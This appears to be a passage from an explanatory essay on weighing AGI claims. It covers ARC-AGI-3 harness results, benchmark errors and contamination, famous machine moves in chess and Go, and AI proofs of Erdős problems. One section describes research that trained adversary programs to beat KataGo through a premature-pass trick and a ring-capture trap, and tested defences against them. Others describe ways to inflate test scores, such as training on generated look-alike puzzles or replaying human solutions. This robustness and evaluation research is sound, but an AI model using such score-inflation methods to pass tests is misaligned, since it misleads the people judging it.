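| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

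With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected Astra's score. The 99.9% is the best of six similar results, and a difference of a point or two between them may be chance. With the Standard harness, the amount of reasoning affected the score a great deal, but more did not always help. Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which this harness keeps. If so, the Standard score partly measures how well a model records its thinking in its replies.

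Astra's advantage over the human baseline on 96% of levels also came from the Provider Adapter. At the maximum setting, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they solved a game. ARC Prize now reports that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules.

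The 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempt before bonuses. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". Astra meets that efficiency standard here only if efficiency is measured by the number of actions.

### Which score belongs to the model?

ARC Prize prefers a common harness partly because it allows a fair comparison between companies. It also worries that people can build their own intelligence into a harness. Before the launch, it had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no harness and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The harness evidently supplied a strategy that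 worked in some games and did not help in others. ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should manage without such help, like a person who takes the test knowing nothing about the games.

OpenAI argues for testing the whole system because that is what customers use. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a task, as they do in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. Turning on retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm that these settings matter.

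Unlike the Duke harness, the two features are general tools for long tasks and contain no strategy for puzzle games. The human players could remember their plans from one move to the next, and a person who forgot them after every action would presumably do badly too. The Provider Adapter therefore seems the fairer test for comparing Astra with people.

Astra's 62.7% is the right score to compare with those of earlier models, and it is still a very large improvement on Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, instead compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result for new models.

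ARC Prize also tested Astra with a more elaborate harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In the maze game, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, because the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports a score of 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, compared with the model's official 30.16%. Such claims need confirmation on hidden games. *Schema* (2026) explains that ARC Prize does not release those games for general academic use, and that a program can score 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. ARC Prize published such a program to demonstrate this.

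Researchers also disagree about what the games measure. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores depend on perception rather than planning. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper had ruled this out because Opus 4.6 could score 97.1% on a game in the existing format once it had the right strategy. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the Duke harness let the model write code to extract and transform information from earlier frames, which may have helped it perceive the grid. If perception does limit the scores, a model can fail ARC-AGI-3 because it misreads the grid, the same construct validity problem that Khoja and Hiscott's results suggest for visual reasoning puzzles.

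### The AGI claims of September 2026

Like Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman believed that AGI had arrived, and he described Astra's release as the beginning of "the AGI era". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as saying that people may later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model".

ARC Prize disagreed. Its researchers called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but said they were not claiming that it was AGI. Co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to call it that. The games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals. Most problems outside them have none of these features.

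The history of ARC Prize's tests supports this caution, because programs without broad abilities have made progress on them. The winning entry in a 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3 scored 12.58% on three hidden games with a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program without any neural network that scores 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, for $0.000035 per puzzle. Neither program can hold a conversation, though both scored far below Astra.

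AGI Society compared Astra with a much longer list of proposed tests, including the ten tasks suggested by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for two of the oldest proposals. One was Alan Turing's imitation game, which tests whether a machine can converse like a person. The other was the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must produce something its designers cannot explain from how they built it. The list also includes the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, an ability that a high score on ARC-AGI-3 does not demonstrate.

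AGI Society also collected OpenAI's published results for Astra on practical computer work. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, all much lower than 99.9%. Without a human baseline, it is hard to know whether an ordinary office worker would score above or below 41.4%.

According to TNW, the testing company Artificial Analysis found little overall progress. Astra scored 61 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. That was the same score as the model it replaced and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra invented fewer false answers on a knowledge test, but it got worse at reasoning about long documents and at scientific programming. Its leap on ARC-AGI-3 therefore did not extend to every ability, and Hassabis's standard rules out this kind of jagged profile.

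Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also thought it was too early to say AGI had arrived. CNA, citing a *Financial Times* report of September 16, adds that he was still comfortable with his forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028. None of the three is a neutral judge, since Legg works for one of OpenAI's competitors, and Brockman and Huang run companies that benefit from excitement about AI.

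Ben Goertzel, an early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, complained instead that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. This is a demanding standard, since a system could fall short of it and still do more than most people can.

### When the test is wrong

Faulty questions matter most when scores approach the maximum, because they may cause the remaining failures. FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is an example. When Epoch launched its hardest section, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, which corresponds to 42 of the 43. It later solved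 the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated.

Scores from before and after the correction are not strictly comparable, because a model that solved a problem correctly was marked wrong if the official answer was wrong. But the correction cannot explain most of the improvement. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a solver who made no mistakes would have scored 58%, far above the best model's 5%.

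OpenAI found a different kind of fault in SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability. Its problems come from real software projects, and automatic checks test whether a model's solution works. OpenAI's audit, published in February 2026, covered the 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the total. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had checks that rejected correct solutions. For example, a check might require a function name that isn't given in the problem. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and concluded that the test was no longer a useful measure of programming ability.

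The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which it chose because errors of this kind were likely there. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of all 500. Looking only at failures is an efficient way to find checks that reject good programs, but it would miss most checks that accept bad ones, because those turn up among the successes.

The human score can be wrong too. ARC Prize's leaderboard gave people 100% on ARC-AGI-2, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, argues that the test's technical report implies about 53%. The 98% human score on the original ARC-AGI, by contrast, came from one person who attempted all 100 problems. If the post is right, a model scoring 60% on ARC-AGI-2 would have looked far worse than people while doing better than the average participant.

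Companies can also revise the scores they report. TNW reports that *Fortune* compared saved copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement and found that five figures had changed after publication. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath, for example, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI did not regard the changes as cheating, but suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published score.

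### How examiners detect contamination

Models receive ARC-AGI puzzles as grids of numbers, each of which stands for a colour. ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2 without naming the test or explaining the colours, but the model's reasoning still correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta. This is good evidence that its training data included ARC puzzles, though not that it included the hidden ones.

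If a model repeatedly gives the official answer to questions where that answer is wrong, it has probably seen the answer key.

Examiners can also compare a model's scores on public and hidden questions, since a much higher score on the public ones suggests that the model has practised on them. This works only if the two sets are equally difficult. Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, but ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden games harder, so the gap is not evidence that Sol had practised on the public ones.

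Testing on new material avoids part of the problem. OpenAI, for example, cites Sol's success at *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training cutoff. Even then, a model may have learned a good deal from earlier games of the same type.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a form of contamination that is harder to detect. A developer can have a model generate millions of puzzles similar to those in a test, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The test's hidden questions are then no longer new to the model, even though none of them has leaked. The paper suggests that something like this happened with the first two ARC-AGI tests, deliberately or not.

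### Corrections and moved goalposts

Examiners eventually have to replace a saturated test, and sceptics of AI can abuse this by raising the standard every time a machine meets it. One way to tell whether a replacement is legitimate is to ask whether the examiner had a reason for it before knowing which system would pass.

On this criterion, ARC Prize's record is fairly good. It ran a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025 and described its plans for the full test in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), published in January, when the winning competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 had scored only 24%. When it launched the new test, it also warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The human baseline was originally the second-best of ten players, as The Decoder reported at the launch. In its biggest change to the scoring, ARC Prize replaced this with the median player because one unusually lucky run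 could set the standard for a level. Together with a higher cap on level scores, the change raised machines' results by about half a percentage point.

ARC Prize's statements about AGI are harder to assess. When it released its data on human players, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Now that Astra has beaten the baseline, ARC Prize says that this is not proof of AGI. The two positions are compatible, because failing a test that people can pass may show that a system lacks general intelligence even if passing it does not show the opposite. But an examiner who holds this view can keep adding tests forever. To avoid this, the examiner would have to state in advance which set of tests would be enough.

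Artificial Analysis has changed its Intelligence Index several times since Astra's release. On the version TNW reported, Astra was five points behind Fable 5.1. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Astra scored 57 on version 5, eight points ahead of Fable 5.1, and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 59. Astra and Fable 5.1 may have switched places only because the index now uses different tasks.

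*Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, an article in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, reports that the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of per cent overnight when version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index came out. This version has many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, which the newspaper thinks favour expensive American models. The new index corrected a fault if the Chinese models fell because their developers had tuned them to the old public questions, but it now measures something different if they fell because they handle ambiguous instructions badly. Artificial Analysis could distinguish between these explanations by publishing results for secret tasks that are not ambiguous.

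ARC Prize is considering how its next test could measure open-ended innovation and an AI system's ability to improve itself. This may be a bigger change than any it has made before, because it could defend the first three ARC-AGI tests by showing that ordinary people had solved every problem, usually within minutes. Unless it can show that ordinary people can solve the innovation problems too, it will be asking machines for something that many people cannot do, and its test battery will have become a kind of breakthrough test.

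## Moves and games by machines that impressed experts

Any test of innovation needs experts to judge what a machine has produced, and experts have long made such judgements about board games. Chess and Go masters have several times taken a machine's move as a sign of insight. These cases are easier to check than most, because every game has a result and the program's designers can sometimes explain how the program chose a move.

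### Deep Blue's misread move

In May 1997, world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a six-game rematch against IBM's computer Deep Blue. He won the first game, but Deep Blue's odd rook move on move 44 puzzled him. According to Boyd of the University of Houston, the statistician Nate Silver later argued that Kasparov took the move as a sign of superior intelligence and that it badly shook his confidence.

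Murray Campbell, one of the three IBM computer scientists who designed Deep Blue, gave Silver a simpler explanation. According to an article that Chess Daily News republished, Campbell blamed a bug, saying that the machine had been unable to select a move and had picked one at random.

Many retellings combine this move with another one. Kasparov and others suspected that a human had intervened during the match, because one move seemed too sophisticated for a computer. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan called it "an incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead". Klint Finley notes in his article that some people place it at the end of the first game and others at the start of the second. Seirawan can hardly have meant the rook move, since Deep Blue was losing when it made that move and Kasparov won one move later. The bug probably explains only one of the two moves that impressed Kasparov.

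Deep Blue won the match 3½ to 2½, but Boyd cautions that nobody will ever fully know how the random move affected Kasparov's play. According to The Independent's *Chess* column, the fifth game, a draw, did more to break his spirit. In the sixth he fell into a known opening trap and resigned after 19 moves.

IBM's *Deep Blue* page quotes Kasparov as saying that he had seen "something similar to an artificial intellect". Yet Deep Blue was built only for chess. EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* says it had more than 200 special chess chips, which let it examine over 100 million moves per second. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, IBM released the machine's detailed logs only after decommissioning it, and the logs showed several big mistakes. Without them, Kasparov had to interpret the moves using his own idea of what a computer could do.

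### Move 37

In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid to surround territory, and can capture each other's stones by surrounding them. Nobody has traced AlphaGo's most famous move to a bug.

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo left a group of stones in the lower half of the board and played elsewhere, directly below one of Lee's white stones. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes *Wired* as saying that the move might have made sense in another situation but was completely unexpected in that one. Professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo and then advised its developers, was also confused, but after about ten seconds he saw how the stone connected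 with others on the board.

Google said after the match that, based on its data, the chance of a human playing the move was 1 in 10,000. This figure is an estimate of human habits and doesn't measure how good the move was. AlphaGo could make such estimates because it was first trained on thousands of expert games. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo has a policy network, which selects moves, and a value network, which predicts the winner. The 1 in 10,000 figure probably came from a policy network trained on the expert games.

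After learning to copy those games, AlphaGo played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, which reinforced the strategies that won. During a match, it searched ahead through the most promising moves and chose the one most likely to lead to a win. It could therefore choose a move that its model of human players rated as very unlikely.

Move 37 was remarkable because it was good as well as rare. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing a particular move is less remarkable than it sounds. A Go board has about 325 empty points at move 37, and if 300 of them each had that chance, a human would still choose one of those 300 about 3% of the time. Strong players rarely choose most such moves because they are bad, while beginners play them often.

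The evidence that the move was good comes from the rest of the game, which AlphaGo won. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) calls the move decisive and writes that about 100 moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. But a single win cannot show how much one move contributed. In his log of the match, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) quotes a professional commentator who thought Lee lost because of mistakes in overtime. A better check would be to have strong programs finish the game many times from that position, with and without the move.

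Lee said he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him it was creative. In *What was so great about Move 37?*, a forum discussion, one participant asked whether AlphaGo's extensive search made the move less impressive. Another replied that the search made AlphaGo more likely to find the move, and that nobody could answer the question without first defining creativity. A search can find something that people have missed for centuries, but this does not show that the program could find anything outside Go.

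Surprise at a result depends on what the observer expected, and the Go professionals' expectations of AlphaGo were out of date. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, Go experts had found errors in AlphaGo's October 2015 games against Fan Hui. Its developers spent the following months making it much stronger. Google said that even the developers did not expect it to beat Lee by four games to one. Their surprise was a good reason to study the program more closely, but Google still said that AlphaGo was a long way from a machine that could flexibly perform the full range of human intellectual tasks.

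### Move 78 and the attacks on later programs

Lee won the fourth game with a surprising move of his own. AlphaGo held a strong position until Lee played move 78, which commentators called brilliant. AlphaGo made a mistake on the next move and resigned after move 180. Google estimated the chance of a human playing move 78 at 1 in 10,000 as well. Because AlphaGo searched only the lines it rated as promising, it may not have examined such an unlikely reply enough.

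AlphaGo made another strange move early in the fifth game. Hassabis wrote in his log that it seemed to be an error but might have been a good new idea. AlphaGo won, and even its developers could not immediately tell whether the move was brilliant or bad.

Later experiments revealed a much more consistent weakness in Go programs. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo by playing against it. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to the network's internal values.

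The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A Go game ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while a few stray enemy stones still stood in its territory. Human players would normally treat those stones as captured, but under the computer rules that KataGo used, they stopped the territory from counting. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Once KataGo followed a simple rule against passing too soon, the adversary lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

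Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the corrected program and got a different attack. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour a move on good home hardware, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Amateurs could beat the adversary.

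People can use the same trick. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the trap to the program's training. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against one new version, but after further training it won 47% of games against the same network with more search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated nine rounds of training an attacker with training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the old type was causing the weakness.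 They trained new adversaries against each defence, with these results:

| Defence | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known traps (KataGo, December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known traps (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

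The defences helped. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers in most games. The adversary that won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096. But none of the defences stopped every new attack, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues say people can easily explain to a novice how to avoid the ring. In December 2025, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* still cited KataGo's defeats as an example of how vulnerable game-playing programs can be.

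The ring attack also works against several other programs trained in a similar way, though Wang and colleagues did not attack AlphaGo itself. They cite an experiment by Timbers and colleagues, whose adversary won 65% of games against a copy of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, that used a moderate amount of search. A program can therefore play many moves that professionals admire without reliably grasping something that amateurs understand.

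These results also cast doubt on Hassabis's proposal to have a panel of experts look for flaws in a candidate AGI. Professionals and enthusiasts had been practising with KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. A panel would probably do better if it also trained programs to search for flaws.

### Could a machine invent a game like Go?

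Hassabis now treats Move 37 as only a glimpse of creativity. In his March 2026 essay, he again asks for a system that could invent a game as deep as Go. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art*, that true creativity means forming a new concept rather than extrapolating from what people already know.

Narrow programs can invent games. The first automated attempt, according to *GAVEL* (2024), was METAGAME, which generated chess-like games by choosing rules at random from templates, with probabilities fixed by its designer. In 2007, Cameron Browne's program Ludi produced two board games that a publisher released in 2009. *Rules and mechanics*, a textbook chapter by Nelson, Togelius and colleagues, including Browne, calls Ludi perhaps the most successful example of automatically generated game rules.

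Ludi used an evolutionary method, combining and altering the rules of existing games to make new ones. It played the new games itself and scored them on a broad range of measures. A program can calculate measures such as how long games last or how often the first player wins without any experience of enjoying a game. Games with good scores could then supply rules for the next generation.

People played the games that Ludi generated and ranked them. Nathan (2018), in *Cameron Browne's "Automatic generation and evaluation of recombination games"*, reports that they liked Ndengrod, since renamed Pentalath, best and Yavalath second. Ludi also generated the games' names.

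In Yavalath, players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells. A player wins by making four in a row but loses by making three in a row first. Browne (2011), in *Evolutionary Game Design*, explains that this simple combination gives the game its tactics, because a player can force the opponent's replies. For example, if White threatens to complete a row of four and Black can block it only by making a row of three, Black loses whether or not Black blocks.

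Browne also found that the first player can always win Yavalath unless the players add a balancing rule. This alone does not make it a bad game, since Go needs a correction too. In Lee's match against AlphaGo, the second player received 7.5 extra points.

In an article also titled *Evolutionary Game Design*, Browne reports that Yavalath ranked in the top 2.5% of abstract board games. SIGEVO's *Computer designed board game wins 2012 Humies* reports that Browne was most surprised that Ludi could accurately predict whether people would enjoy a game. He had written the program himself, so a system can surprise even a designer who knows how it works.

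Ludi did not need general intelligence to achieve this success. Browne had supplied the source games, the format for describing rules and the measures of quality, and Ludi searched among the possibilities they allowed. It could not have used the same abilities to design a bridge or answer a question about history. *GAVEL* uses a language model to alter the rules, which makes the search more flexible, but it still relies on automatic measures to decide which games are good.

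Yavalath also falls far short of Hassabis's standard, because a game can be popular among abstract games without being as deep as Go. But a more powerful program of the kind that invented Yavalath might produce a game that meets it. AlphaZero can teach itself any two-player game in which both players see the whole board, starting with only the rules. Developers could combine it with a rule generator and look for games in which players keep improving for a very long time. If this produced a rival to Go, it would be a great achievement by a system that could only invent and play board games.

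The invention would be better evidence of general intelligence if it came from a system that already did many other kinds of work and wasn't given a ready-made list of rules and measures. Even then, experts would need time to judge it. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years. It took about that long to find KataGo's weakness in Go, a game people had studied for centuries.

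## Erdős's open problems and the counting of failures

An open problem in mathematics gives a machine much more room for originality than Go, where a program chooses among the legal moves of one game, yet mathematicians can still check whether the machine's proof is correct. AI companies have often tested their models on the problems of Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of questions in papers and letters. He offered prizes for many of them, from $10 or $25 for a minor question to thousands of dollars for one he considered important.

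In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting these problems on a website, because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. By September 2026 the site contained 1,217 problems, of which 652 were still open, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

Bloom meant the list for his own use, but it suited AI developers. Many of the problems take only a sentence or two to state, and anyone can try them. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* adds that most belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in the rest of mathematics. The problems also vary so much in difficulty that even a fairly weak system might solve a few. Some have occupied whole subfields for decades, while others had received almost no attention before Bloom listed them. A report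 that a machine has solved "an Erdős problem" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which one.

### "Open" did not mean unsolved

In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and had made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes both posts, and The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

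Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes his explanation that "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted his post.

Weil had skipped one of the four questions for a discovery claim, whether the solutions were new. They may well have been correct, since mathematicians had already published them. But their age also changed the answer to another of the questions, because people had done the mathematics and GPT-5 had searched the literature. Sellke had accurately described the problems as "listed as open", and Weil wrongly changed this to "previously unsolved".

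Amateurs made the same mistake. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from a language model. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved without human help. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. By January 4 the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof.

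Later that month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported a more systematic search, in which it ran the company's Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom listed as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Finding old solutions is useful to mathematicians, but it is evidence of a different ability from producing new ones.

### The unit distance conjecture

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced a much more important result. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

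Erdős found that a rescaled grid does better. A point in a grid of whole numbers has four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5² allows diagonal steps as well as straight ones. Shrinking the grid by a factor of five therefore gives each interior point twelve partners at distance 1. Choosing a suitable distance for each grid size gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total grows only slightly faster than n.

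Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. Most experts believed him, partly because other mathematicians had proved a matching limit for most other ways of measuring distance, as Morrison notes in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*. OpenAI's model proved him wrong by showing that, for infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

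The result concerns growth, and the new bound matters only for enormous numbers of points. With a billion points, n^1.014 is only about 1.3 billion, fewer than the roughly 2 billion unit-distance pairs in a square grid. The true growth rate is also still unknown, and the best upper bound has been n^(4/3) since 1984.

OpenAI (2026) explains how the proof works. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The number of steps of a given length depends on how numbers factor in this system. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce many more steps of length 1. It used two tools from algebraic number theory, infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory, to show that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew these tools well,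 but nobody had successfully applied them to this problem.

A group of outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper with a simpler version. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote there that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who called the proof the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself. Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI seven months earlier, asked whether mathematicians now understood discrete geometry better and answered with "a moderated yes".

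OpenAI chose who saw the proof in advance and published the comments itself, so some caution about the praise is reasonable. Later work is better evidence of the result's importance. Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

OpenAI says the proof came from a general-purpose model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. If so, the result is better evidence of generality than AlphaGo's Move 37. But it does not show how well the model would do at unrelated work, and OpenAI did not release the model.

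### How many attempts lie behind a success

The model solved the unit distance problem while OpenAI was testing it on "a collection of Erdős problems". OpenAI's announcement does not give the size of the collection. In August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it described as a selection of results. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, cites a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians in which Terence Tao objected that developers announce successes but not failures. The paper describes the announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator".

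A simple calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of solving any one problem, and its developer tries 1,000 problems. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 63%:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63

Suppose another system has a 10% chance on each problem and its developer tries only ten, which gives it about a 65% chance of at least one success. This system is a hundred times more likely to solve any given problem, but the two developers are almost equally likely to have a success to announce. Anyone who hears only that a system has solved an open problem cannot tell which kind of system it is. Judging from reported successes without counting the failures is an error known as a selection effect.

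The calculation assumes that the problems are equally hard and that success on one does not affect the chance of success on another. Neither is true of Erdős problems. Their difficulty varies widely, so the first to be solved are likely to be the easy ones. Bloom says that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for the unit distance conjecture and two others, which had been the subject of many papers.

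A selection effect does not make a proof less correct or important. The unit distance conjecture would still be false if OpenAI's model had failed on ten thousand other problems. The failures matter only when someone uses the success to predict what the model can do next, as a claim about general intelligence requires.

A stated denominator also needs checking. In May 2026 a second DeepMind team announced that its system had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the team counted formal statements, some of which were parts or variants of the same problem. The nine statements came from seven problems, and the system unambiguously solved only four of them.

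### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

To measure a success rate properly, Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI fixed the list of problems first. In August 2026 Bloom chose the open problems he considered most interesting and apparently most difficult. He required that a solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it. The list has 68 conjectures from 65 problems, and Epoch AI published it in September as FrontierMath Erdős.

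Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture and must prove or disprove it in Lean. The attempt ends when the model succeeds, spends $300 or works for 72 hours. The model has no internet access and no human help, but it can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A separate program checks that the model has proved exactly the required statement without adding assumptions.

This design largely settles the four questions before the test begins. Lean checks correctness, using open problems rules out copying a known solution, the ban on human help establishes who did the work, and Bloom has already judged each problem's importance. Experts still need time to decide whether a proof contains a significant new idea, because even a famous problem may need only a small change to existing methods.

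The fixed budget matters as much as the fixed list, because a developer who can retry failed problems indefinitely will usually solve more of them. A success rate therefore means little without a limit on spending.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra later solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, which have known answers. A high score on hard problems that people have already solved therefore does not imply a high success rate on open ones.

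Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different software. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at least once.

| Problem | What Erdős or others conjectured | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, the largest number must be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
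| 74 | Certain infinite networks can need infinitely many colours although every finite part is almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The pairwise sums of n numbers involve many different primes, more than any multiple of log n for large n | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
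| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 is the growth exponent for some forbidden two-colourable network | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 shows why the rules matter. It dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and Adamczewski and Bloom think it was probably the oldest of his problems still open. It concerns sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. During the official run, Astra showed that the largest number in such a set of n numbers can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ, but this success does not count towards the 3%.

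OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch calculated spending using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, so the unsuccessful attempts had cost $545 to $572 each. Epoch recalculated the costs and excluded the disproof of Problem 1 because it had cost $405.

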